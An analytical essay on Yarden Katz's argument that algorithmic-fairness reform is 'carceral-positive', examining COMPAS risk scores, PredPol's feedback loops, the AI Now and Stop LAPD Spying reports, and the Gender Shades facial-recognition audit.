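# Yarden Katz's Critique of Algorithmic Fairness and "Carceral-Positive" AI Reform

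## What Katz means by "carceral-positive", and the example of risk assessment

Researchers in algorithmic fairness define, measure and try to reduce differences in how algorithms treat groups of people. Some of their best-known work concerns criminal justice. American courts and police departments use statistical software to help decide whom to watch and whom to detain, and Black people make up a disproportionate share of those they lock up. The researchers usually aim to make the software less biased. In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz argues that this work helps the institutions that use the software, and he calls the reasoning behind it "carceral-positive logic". "Carceral" here covers police, courts, prisons, immigration detention and the surveillance that serves them.

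Katz has a doctorate in cognitive sciences from MIT and held a fellowship in systems biology at Harvard Medical School, according to the introduction to *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, DigiLabour's interview about the book. Katz worked in academic AI during the early 2000s, and Katz's *Publications* page still lists papers from that work, on software that reasons in formal logic. The book's preface describes the years since as a slow unlearning.

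Katz argues in the book that AI serves white supremacy by advancing the projects of states and companies. Katz uses "white supremacy" to mean a social order in which white people hold most of the power and resources. Katz also argues that AI resembles whiteness in form. Who counts as white has changed over time, but the category has continued to serve those who held land and power. Katz sees the same pattern in the label "AI", which meant programs full of hand-written rules in the 1970s and statistics on large data sets in the 2010s, while its military and corporate patrons stayed much the same. Katz describes this pattern with the historian Cedric Robinson's phrase "makeshift patchwork", which refers to a changing mixture of science and law that keeps a racial order going as people resist it.

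The carceral argument builds on that idea of adaptation. Katz argues that once social movements had made mass incarceration hard to defend, a new kind of specialist began discussing AI in the movements' vocabulary. Katz calls these researchers and institutes "critical AI experts" and says they criticise AI in terms of social justice while depending on technology companies. The main examples are the institutes AI Now and Data & Society.

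### A strict definition and a loose one

In the book's fourth chapter, Katz defines carceral-positive logic as reasoning that "both justifies and calls to expand the carceral system". It uses progressive-sounding and technical language, and it hides institutional violence and its history. The name follows other "-positive" coinages, which invite people to feel better about something. Katz contrasts it with the politics of "law and order". Politicians who campaign on that slogan defend prisons openly, and their opponents know what they are facing, whereas carceral-positive reasoning is phrased in the opponents' own language.

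To meet Katz's demanding definition of "carceral-positive", a person must defend the carceral system and seek more of it through their proposals; merely working on police software is not enough. Katz tries to show that reform proposals meet this standard. Proposals to curate, maintain and audit police data, Katz writes, all direct more resources to the computing systems used in surveillance and to the companies that profit from them. Katz calls this the "expansionist dimension" of carceral-positive logic.

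Katz counts more money, data and expert oversight as expansion of the carceral system. A reader who cares mainly about how many people are locked up might disagree, since a county could pay for an expensive audit and then jail fewer people.

Katz defines the term more loosely in the DigiLabour interview, saying that carceral-positive logic "doesn't fundamentally challenge the carceral state" and gives it a progressive veneer. This definition omits the call for expansion, but Katz later treats expansion as an aggravating feature, saying that the institutes' proposals in practice "even imply augmenting" the system. Katz's example is work to make facial recognition less biased against marginalised groups, which Katz considers carceral-positive even if the people doing it have good intentions.

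Another set of reforms shows why the difference between the strict and loose definitions matters. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critiques of the field, reports a complaint by Ochigame and colleagues that fairness metrics crowd out measures to reduce imprisonment. These measures are ending cash bail, repealing mandatory minimum sentences, and imposing fewer and shorter prison terms. Each would shrink the system, so none is carceral-positive in the strict sense. But each would also leave courts and prisons standing, and its supporters commonly argue for it in the name of racial justice. All of them therefore seem to be carceral-positive on the loose definition, as would almost any reform short of abolition.

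If "carceral-positive" covers both ending cash bail and improving a face-matching product, then calling a reform carceral-positive doesn't show that it does harm, only that the reformer is not an abolitionist. Katz makes the stronger claim that fairness work helps sustain prisons, and only the strict definition supports that claim.

### Risk assessment and the COMPAS dispute

Risk assessment does not fit the strict definition neatly, because many of its supporters want it in order to jail fewer people. A risk assessment is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. *Racializing Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that developers search a large set of records on past defendants for factors, such as criminal history, age and gender, that correlate with these outcomes. They weight each factor, rank new defendants by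 how closely they resemble the people who were rearrested or missed court, and convert the ranking into a category of low, medium or high risk. A judge sees the category when deciding on bail or a sentence. Early versions date from the 1930s. The article divides legal scholars into those who think the right tool could reduce the prison population and those who see the tools as another way for the state to govern poor and Black people through criminal law.

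Katz discusses risk assessment in only a short passage. Katz writes that software in several states systematically assigns higher risk scores to African Americans, and that the critical experts respond by identifying which groups it disadvantages and trying to reduce the bias. Following the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, Katz objects that talk of "at-risk" populations draws attention away from institutions. Katz says more bluntly in the interview with DigiLabour that experts ask whether software is more or less biased than the "artisanal" judgments of judges, while nobody asks why there is such a large industry around prisons.

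The standard case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the company Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the tool. Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records, and it kept the exact calculation secret. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. The forecasts were right about equally often for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but the types of error differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black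 defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe answered that a tool with similar accuracy for both races is fair. ProPublica replied that this is the view of the judges who use the tool, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal would see it very differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of ProPublica's story remains.

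Both sides could be right about the numbers because they were measuring different things. Northpointe's side appeals to calibration, which means that people with the same score should have the same chance of rearrest, whatever their race. ProPublica's side appeals to error rates. In general, the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when one group has a higher rate of rearrest than the other, as Black defendants in Broward County did. Weinberg attributes that difference to past discrimination.

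The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a tool simply flags people or does not. Calibration then requires, among other things, equal precision, which is the share of flagged people whom police do in fact rearrest. Let *p* be the share of a group that police rearrest, and let the miss rate be the share of those people whom the tool failed to flag. In a group of *N* people the tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − miss rate). The number it flags wrongly is that figure multiplied by (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

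false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the only term on the right that can differ is *p* / (1 − *p*). That term is 1 when the rearrest rate is 50% and one third when it is 25%. The group with the higher rearrest rate must therefore have three times the false positive rate. A developer can close the gap only by letting precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same rearrest rate, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

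### What equal error rates leave open

Suppose the developers choose equal false positive rates. In this example, which does not come from Katz, two groups of 1,000 defendants each come before a court that detains everyone its tool flags. Group A contains 500 people who would have no new arrest if released, and Group B contains 750. The tool starts with false positive rates of 40% for Group A and 20% for Group B.

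| Policy | Wrongly detained, Group A | Wrongly detained, Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 40% and 20% | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| 20% for both groups | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 40% for both groups | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detain everyone | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |

The last four rows all achieve perfect parity. In one, the court releases 100 people who would have been jailed for nothing under the original tool, and in another it jails 150 more. Parity does not determine how many people a court detains, so a county could pass the test whether it closed its jail or filled it.

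This supports much of Katz's argument. A researcher who works only on the gap between 40% and 20% has taken no position on whether the court should detain 250 harmless people or 500, and Katz is concerned with how many people are jailed. But the same table is evidence against applying Katz's charge to all fairness work. Moving from the first row to the second is a fairness correction of the kind Katz describes, and it sends fewer people to jail. With no better information, though, a tool that flags fewer people in Group A will also miss more of those who are later rearrested. Whether such a correction is carceral-positive in the strict sense depends on which way the developers close the gap and what else they ask for.

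Fairness researchers can reply that nobody should use the metric as a target. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) restates the view, from a textbook he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, that equal error rates are a meaningful measure but no fairness metric should be a constraint to satisfy. A metric is at best a diagnostic that may alert people to discrimination in the whole decision-making system. ProPublica's figures worked as a diagnostic in this sense, and it would be strange to say that they justified the courts of Broward County or gave a reason to expand them.

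Institutions and vendors do use metrics as certificates. Narayanan describes how hiring-software vendors advertise the bias audits they have passed but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let anyone independently test whether their products predict anything. Weinberg recounts an older case from Ochigame's history of algorithmic fairness. When American civil rights and feminist activists attacked the use of risk classes to price insurance, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter. The public argument moved from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate. This manoeuvre, which worked decades before anyone audited an algorithm for a court, is very close to the one Katz accuses the critical experts of helping with. Weinberg's survey also complicates Katz's account of who funds what, because it was funded by a US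 National Science Foundation programme run in collaboration with Amazon, whose assumptions about the benefits of AI Weinberg openly disputes.

### Narayanan's criticism, without abolition

Narayanan helped to build the field and now thinks that it has prevented little harm. In the essay's thought experiment, ProPublica found no racial disparity in COMPAS, but several objections to the justice of using it remain. Risk-based detention jails people for what they might do. Defendants cannot easily understand or challenge a score. Imprisonment also burdens prisoners' neighbourhoods, and a tool may be a superficial fix that delays deeper reform. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, starts from a similar worry that algorithms can meet mathematical standards of fairness and still make oppression worse. Green looks for a "substantive" fairness to replace the formal kind.

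Katz could agree with nearly all of Narayanan's argument up to this point, but they disagree about the remedy. Katz hoped that activists would refuse AI and the institutions behind it (Sirvent 2020, in *BAR Book Forum*). Narayanan wants researchers to study and redesign the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy": the software, the officials who use it, the thresholds they apply and the appeals they allow. Katz's argument also depends on the claim that small improvements forestall larger ones. Narayanan remarks that many scholars assert this and that it is hard to test empirically. That seems right, and nobody has shown whether fairer scores delay the closing of prisons.

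The limited evidence on detention does not clearly support either side. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which replacing judges' decisions with algorithmic predictions could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, while also reducing racial disparities. Refusing to improve the system would mean giving up a reduction in jailing that matters a great deal to people detained before trial. But these figures describe what a policy could achieve, and judges do not always follow the policy. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants gained more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within a single county the gains were similar, so no adjustment to the scores would have removed the overall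 disparity.

Stevenson and Mayson, whose work Narayanan also discusses, took up the question that parity leaves open. They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so harmful that, the researchers concluded, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify the people who pose such a risk. Stevenson and Mayson, whom Katz would presumably class as experts, thus use surveys and cost-benefit reasoning to argue against most detention on grounds of risk. Their argument uses progressive language and technical methods, but it neither justifies the system nor asks for more of it. It is therefore not carceral-positive under the strict definition, though it may well be under the loose one, since it leaves trials and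 prisons in place.

### Whether the argument depends on what AI can do

One part of the book has aged badly. Katz calls the claim that AI systems match or exceed human thought an "epistemic forgery", a fiction about knowledge that serves power. The evidence came from the systems of the 2010s. One program that played Atari games needed the equivalent of about 38 days of practice, and a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that required longer-term planning. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines of the proof with several checking programs. A general dismissal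 of the claim that machines rival human thought is no longer tenable.

Katz's carceral argument mostly doesn't depend on AI being inaccurate. Katz holds that AI's products need not be accurate to be politically useful, which leaves open that an accurate product could be useful to a prison too. Katz also told DigiLabour that algorithms are inert and cannot throw anyone in prison, and this would remain true of an accurate risk score, since a judge would still sign the order and a guard would still lock the door. Accurate prediction would instead weaken the wider thesis that AI is a hollow label, and the suspicion that experts who expect AI to change the courts are promoting a fiction. It would also make the COMPAS dispute less serious, because calibration and equal error rates conflict less as errors decrease, but it would not answer the objection to jailing people for things they have not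 done.

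## Predictive policing: auditing the data or ending the practice

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so it affects people well before a judge sees a risk score. Katz devotes much more space to it than to risk assessment. The book's main evidence for carceral-positive logic is a comparison of two reports on predictive policing, one from the AI Now Institute and one from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. The coalition is a volunteer group, and many of its organisers live in heavily policed parts of Los Angeles. Both reports discuss PredPol, the product of a company with the same name.

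### How PredPol turns records into patrols

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded PredPol and adapted its model from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while, and the model treats a recorded crime in the same way. According to The Intercept (2018), the software uses only the type, place and time of each crime. It picks out small areas where certain crimes are most likely that day, and officers plan their patrols around them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the equation for a single area:

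λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted crime rate at time *t*, and μ is the area's background rate. The sum runs over every crime recorded there before *t*, and tᵢ is the time of each one. The number θ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. A new record immediately raises the prediction by θω, and this increase then halves every 0.69/ω days. The increase adds up to θ over time, so if θ is 0.3, the model predicts three further crimes for every ten on record.

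The equation does not include race or income, but each tᵢ is the time of a *recorded* crime, and officers on patrol create some of the records. Ensign and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model of one officer and two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with odds that match the number of past records from each. Any crime the officer finds is added to the records and raises the odds of a return visit, while crime in the other area goes unrecorded. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the initial records, and collecting more data does not bring it to an even split. If a visit turns up crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer ends up going only to the second.

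Residents also report crimes, and in the model their reports do not depend on where the officer went, which weakens the loop but does not remove it. When residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives 53.6% of patrols to the 11% area, which has 52.4% of the crime. The runaway version therefore applies mainly to offences that police find for themselves, such as drug possession. PredPol said that it excluded drug offences and traffic citations, whereas the best-known demonstration of the loop, Lum and Isaac's 2016 simulation of Oakland, used drug crime. That is a fair point in the company's favour, but it assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, when in fact reporting rates differ.

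Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. If police visit an area 90% of the time, the department should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there before it updates the software. In their simulations, PredPol then settled close to the right division of patrols. They warn that the repair may fail where the remaining records do not reflect real crime.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They found a similar feedback loop in traditional hot-spot policing, in which departments send officers to places with high recorded crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, the bias led to extra patrols in white neighbourhoods. A city that cancels its PredPol contract and goes back to hot-spot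 maps will still have a feedback loop, which supports Katz's view that the problem is policing more than algorithms.

### What "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found

Ensign's model assumes that officers honestly record what they see. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), then at New York University's AI Now Institute, examined what happens when they do not. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing during periods for which investigators or courts documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system. Police departments and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers could rarely tell whether the system had used it.

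Chicago is their clearest case. Its police ranked people on a Strategic Subject List by their risk of shooting someone or being shot, and most of the variables came from arrests, which do not always lead to convictions. The version that became public in 2017 contained 398,684 people. More than a third of them had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. Of all Black men under 30 in the city, 56% had a score. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence. The evidence from Maricopa County, Arizona, is much weaker. Four cities there shared data or police resources with a sheriff's office that a federal court had found to be stopping Latino drivers unconstitutionally, but by the paper's own account, nobody has shown that the tainted data reached the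 cities' software.

Richardson and colleagues recommend independent audits, public transparency and continued federal investigations, which the Justice Department had just made harder to pursue. They also want restrictions or bans on using data from periods of unlawful policing, but none of the legal settlements they reviewed contained either. Finally, they call for "mechanisms for the public to know, assess, and reject such systems".

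AI Now had set out a procedure for such reviews in its 2018 framework for "algorithmic impact assessments". In Katz's account, public agencies would tell communities which systems might affect them, give residents a voice in discussions with companies and academics, and open the systems to audits by outside researchers. Agencies would favour vendors that cooperated, use competition to overcome claims of trade secrecy, and build their own expertise.

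### Katz's reading and the report's wording

In *Adaptation, Not Abolition*, the fourth chapter of *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz argues that AI Now's report sounds radical but leaves policing intact. The chapter quotes "racially fraught", a phrase from a draft of the report that became "racially biased" in the published abstract, so Katz was working at least partly from an earlier version.

Katz's first inference is that calling data "dirty" implies that clean data is possible. In one sentence that supports this, Richardson and colleagues write that systems using data from departments with proven misconduct "cannot be relied on to produce valid results without extensive independent auditing", which suggests that an audited system might be reliable. But most of their report contradicts it. They criticise vendors for trying to separate bad data from "presumably 'clean' data", doubt that any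 predictive system using police data could be fair and just, and add that no technical fix can supply crimes that police never recorded. Katz concedes that the report denies there is a simple technical fix, which undermines most of his inference. The remaining problem is that the report offers audits as a condition for using these systems, even though its own argument suggests that no audit could succeed.

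The chapter also cites the report's remark about New Orleans, where the police used a system from the data-mining company Palantir. Katz says that the report faults the department for failing to have the system "scrubbed for errors and irregularities", rather than for using it at all. In the report, the researchers use that phrase about the police data, saying they found no sign that it had been cleaned. They do not recommend cleaning as a remedy, and they conclude that removing known bad cases would probably be inadequate.

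Katz's claim that the report treats police misconduct as a deviation is better supported. The researchers chose departments that the government had already investigated, and they measured "dirty policing" largely by what courts and officials had found unlawful or biased. This method cannot detect harm in lawful policing. Katz gives the example of stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching pedestrians, where the report objects to Chicago's unlawful and discriminatory stops but not to the tactic itself. The researchers do say that all police data reflects a department's priorities, and they point out that police neglect white-collar crime, which is more common than the violent and property crime they pursue. But their objection is that the records misrepresent crime, and more accurate records would not satisfy someone who rejects the police's authority to decide what counts as crime.

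The third inference, that audits expand policing, matters most because Katz's strict definition requires a call for expansion. Audits do cost money, and the 2018 framework would create work for people like its authors. Katz has stronger evidence against Data & Society, which took part in a conference with the Justice Department that recommended making criminal justice data easier to share between systems. But the 2019 report also recommends banning the use of some police data and giving the public the power to reject systems. Katz's chapter mentions neither proposal. PredPol runs on historical crime records, so a department that could not use those records would have little data to run it on. Under the strict definition, the report is at most partly carceral-positive, and its most restrictive proposals are not carceral-positive at all.

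### What the funding shows

Katz attributes the limits of this work to its funding. According to the chapter, Microsoft backed both AI Now and Data & Society, and initiatives supported by the Justice Department also sponsored Data & Society. The first footnote of "Dirty Data" discloses that Kate Crawford was both a co-founder of AI Now and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research.

These facts are a reason to read the work suspiciously, but they don't establish what is in it. The report names PredPol, Palantir and IBM as suppliers of predictive systems, and none of its recommendations would obviously hurt Microsoft. Microsoft's money could explain this, but so could the researchers simply listing the companies that sold predictive systems in the 13 jurisdictions. Evidence that AI Now had softened a draft, or that similar scholars without corporate money reached harsher conclusions, would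 help to decide between these explanations. Katz compares AI Now with the Coalition, which has no such patrons and is far more radical. But the Coalition's members also differ from AI Now's in their politics and their experience of the police, and any of these differences could explain why the Coalition is more radical.

### The Coalition's objection to better data

At the start of *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejects a "top-down policy reform or recommendation approach". It does not seek more transparency or oversight, because it regards policing as "inherently violent and flawed by design". Katz describes how the report places predictive policing in a history that includes slave patrols, colonial expansion and the suppression of social movements. The report also explains PredPol's main equation and traces the earlier work of the academics behind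 it, from models of how people forage for food to forecasts of insurgent activity in Iraq for the US military.

The report also drew on focus groups and a survey of 300 Los Angeles residents. Of the respondents, 76% said police had never stopped them, while 2% said police stopped them between 11 and 30 times a week or more. Two per cent of 300 is six people, too few to estimate how many residents across the city are stopped that often. When asked what they needed, people often mentioned food, shelter and places for children to play, and some called for disarming the police or abolishing the police state. These answers are about where public money should go, which an audit of PredPol would not address.

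Hamid Khan, an organiser with the Coalition, told Katz that AI Now had said nothing new. Khan says researchers announce that police data is dirty and then ask how to clean it, which Khan thinks is impossible. This description is unfair to the 2019 report, since Richardson and colleagues also doubt that anyone can clean the data. Khan also objects that an inquiry into data quality leaves in place the institution that decides what counts as a crime, whom to punish and who profits, and this objection is harder to answer.

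The Coalition had made a more concrete version of the argument in *Predictive Policing* (2016), a letter to the advocacy group Upturn. In its report on predictive policing, Upturn had suggested that police use public health information and victimisation surveys to get a fuller picture than crime records give. The Coalition replied that this would give police personal information that survivors of crime had chosen to keep from them. Upturn's proposal would remedy biased data by giving police more data, so it illustrates Katz's charge of expansion better than anything in "Dirty Data".

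### Mijente and the absorption of dissent

Katz finds a similar contrast in immigration enforcement. Mijente, a migrants' rights group, published a report called *Who's Behind ICE?* about the companies that supply Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. The report makes little use of the concept of AI and describes how cloud computing lets agencies match names, fingerprints and criminal records, so that a record made in a local jail can lead to a deportation. In this case accurate data causes the harm, and correcting errors would make deportation more efficient.

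In June 2019 the University of California, Berkeley, hosted a privacy law conference sponsored by Palantir and Microsoft. Mijente petitioned the university to cut its ties with Palantir but did not mention Microsoft, although Mijente's own report had described Microsoft's work for ICE. AI Now circulated the petition, and its co-director, who also worked for Google, signed a letter opposing Palantir's sponsorship. A month later Mijente co-organised a conference whose poster named seven companies, but not Microsoft or Google. In October Mijente took part in an AI Now symposium. Katz reads these events as the "absorption of organized dissent" by non-profit organisations, a phrase from the scholar Dylan Rodríguez.

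Katz is right to ask about the striking omission of Microsoft, but the chapter gives no evidence that AI Now requested it or that Mijente made it to please an ally. Campaigners often choose one target because a narrow demand is easier to win. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also spoke at the July conference, yet Katz does not conclude that AI Now had absorbed the Coalition.

### What happened in Los Angeles

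The Coalition's campaign also covered Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), a programme that targeted people as well as places. Analysts picked out individuals from arrest reports and from the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone. They used Palantir software to gather further records and give each person a "chronic offender score". Officers sent letters to people with high scores, visited their homes and looked for chances to stop them. A deputy chief told The Intercept that people left the list if police did not stop them. But being on the list made a stop more likely, which created the same kind of feedback loop as PredPol, applied to individuals.

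The Coalition, which had just declared that it did not want more oversight, asked the police department's inspector general to audit these programmes. The Appeal reported that the audit, published in March 2019, found that officers used inconsistent criteria and that 44% of the supposed chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent offence. Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, adds that a fifth had no arrests. The department had already suspended the scoring system after protests, and in April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER. This is the best evidence in the case for auditing, because an official review requested by abolitionists helped to close a programme with ordinary findings about data and criteria.

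The LAPD kept using PredPol after the same audit. The inspector general could not measure the software's effect on crime after eight years, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. A police commissioner asked why the department would not suspend it during the review. According to Courthouse News, Moore answered that a suspension would put officers at a disadvantage, and he promised a manual with "fair and defendable" protocols. That October, the police commission held a vote that the Coalition described as "legitimizing" PredPol. So far, events had fit the pattern Katz describes, in which criticism of the data leads to new rules for using it.

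The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. According to Inverse, it blamed budget limits during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the Coalition credited its own organising. They may both be right, since a department with less money still chooses what to cut. That same month, the department announced a successor, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which promised to use data to "measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability". Rahman, a lawyer and organiser with the Coalition, argues that reform had expanded the harm and made it more durable. The new programme's language closely resembles what Katz had described in a book published that year. Rahman's essay shows that data-driven policing continued under a more progressive name, but not that it grew, because the essay does not compare stops or arrests before and after the change.

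### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Police elsewhere still use forecasts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed system. It warns of feedback loops and notes that there is little research on whether predictive maps are accurate. The auditors' questions are therefore still worth asking. Reformers also still see promise in the technology. Chohlas-Wood (2026) argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* that it can make policing fairer and more effective.

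The most important American development fits Mijente's analysis better than AI Now's, because immigration agents and local officers are sharing data much as Mijente said they would. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans records from automatic licence plate readers and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. The Associated Press revealed the programme in 2025. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police.

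Richardson and colleagues argue that the public should be able to know about such systems and reject them. That demand applies fully here, since people learned of these programmes from journalists. Their central concept of dirty data applies less well, because licence plate readings and bank records do not come from biased arrests. Even if an auditor found them all accurate, police would still be stopping drivers whom they did not suspect of any specific crime.

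## Facial recognition: correcting errors or refusing the technology

Facial recognition is a good test of Katz's complaint that reformers make surveillance work better, because researchers measured the errors of commercial products and the companies then reduced them. Katz's main example is the work of Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found that face-analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she wore a white mask. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against such bias. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published an audit that Katz considers a prime example of carceral-positive logic.

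### What "Gender Shades" measured

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three products that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. Older test sets leaned heavily towards light skin, including one from the US government in which 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++. The products mislabelled these shares of each group:

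| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and skin tones varied widely. Microsoft's product made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, and it mislabelled 23.8% of them.

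Police use facial recognition to find out who someone is. The software compares a face with stored photographs and returns the ones that look similar enough. It can fail to find a person whose photograph is stored (a miss) or return somebody else (a false match). *Gender Shades* measured neither error, because it tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which police rarely need. Buolamwini and Gebru left it to later work to find out whether the same gaps in accuracy appear in identification, but they cited a 2012 study that found lower accuracy for women, Black people and young adults in systems that American police used.

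Identification is also much harder than choosing between two labels. Police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, according to a count that Buolamwini and Gebru cite. If software mistook one person for another once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search through all 117 million would return about 1,170 wrong people. Software with a tenth of that error rate would still return about 117.

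### Katz's argument against better recognition

Katz first argues that the audit was useful to the companies. Microsoft could see from the results which faces its product handled worst, so in Katz's view Buolamwini and Gebru had given a supplier of the carceral system a "quantitative metric of 'diversity'" to optimise. Katz then argues that software which recognises more kinds of people lets the state watch more of them. Buolamwini's video poem "AI, Ain't I a Woman?" (2018), whose title echoes a speech by the abolitionist Sojourner Truth, shows software labelling the anti-lynching journalist Ida B. Wells as male and detecting a toupee on a young Michelle Obama. Katz objects that this imagery makes a request for better corporate software look like a continuation of the Black freedom struggle.

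The paper partly supports Katz's critique. Buolamwini and Gebru write that companies should close the error gaps, and say they do not focus on consent or redress. They warn that a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation and want someone to monitor how police use the technology, but do not ask for a ban.

The companies also responded much as Katz would expect. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three products had improved greatly. In written testimony to Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) noted that the companies had publicly credited better training data, and that their products still did worst on women of colour. But the improvement was in labelling faces male or female. More varied photographs could also improve identification, but Katz gives no evidence that the audit led Microsoft to sell police a better identification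 product.

Katz compares the demand for equal accuracy with a story that the abolitionist scholar Angela Davis tells about chain gangs. Male prisoners in Alabama sued the state, claiming it discriminated against them as men, and the state responded by trying to put women in chain gangs too. Joe Arpaio, a sheriff in Arizona, later put women in chain gangs and called himself an "equal opportunity incarcerator". Katz accepts that Buolamwini's proposals are "a world apart" from Arpaio's, but sees both as appeals to equality that extend the reach of punishment.

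The comparison fits missed matches better than false ones. If software gets better at finding Black people whose photographs police hold, it does bring more of them under surveillance, just as Arpaio's policy brought women into the chain gang. But software that stops confusing an innocent person with a suspect removes a reason for police to arrest that person, and Davis's story contains nothing comparable.

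Katz also gives two commercial examples. In October 2019 The New York Times reported that Google had sought out Black homeless people in Atlanta and collected images of their faces. Google said it wanted a "fair and secure feature" for all skin tones. An essay published by the AI Now Institute raises the same objection as Katz. It describes workers offering homeless people in Atlanta and Los Angeles five-dollar gift cards for face scans, and asks whether researchers should collect more data from people the state already watches closely. But Google wanted the images for a phone-unlocking feature, so the case is better evidence of exploitation in the name of fairness than of expanded policing.

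The second company, AnyVision, is closer to Katz's concern. Backed by Microsoft, it supplied the Israeli military with systems for watching Palestinians in the West Bank. It assured the newspaper Haaretz that its technology would not be biased by gender or race, but equal accuracy would not help a Palestinian who objects to the surveillance itself. The company's assurance shows how easily a military supplier can adopt the language of bias, though it doesn't show that *Gender Shades* influenced AnyVision.

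### Whether being hard to recognise protects people

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, argued against better recognition in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), six months before the audit appeared. Hassein supports the Algorithmic Justice League's goals in the abstract but asks who would gain from machines that could reliably identify Black people. Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising over Freddie Gray's death. Hassein expects the people who control facial recognition to be mostly oppressors, so sees its failures as "temporary advantages" that partly hide Black people from the state. Hassein also suggests wearing glasses that obscure the face from cameras and demanding a ban on police use.

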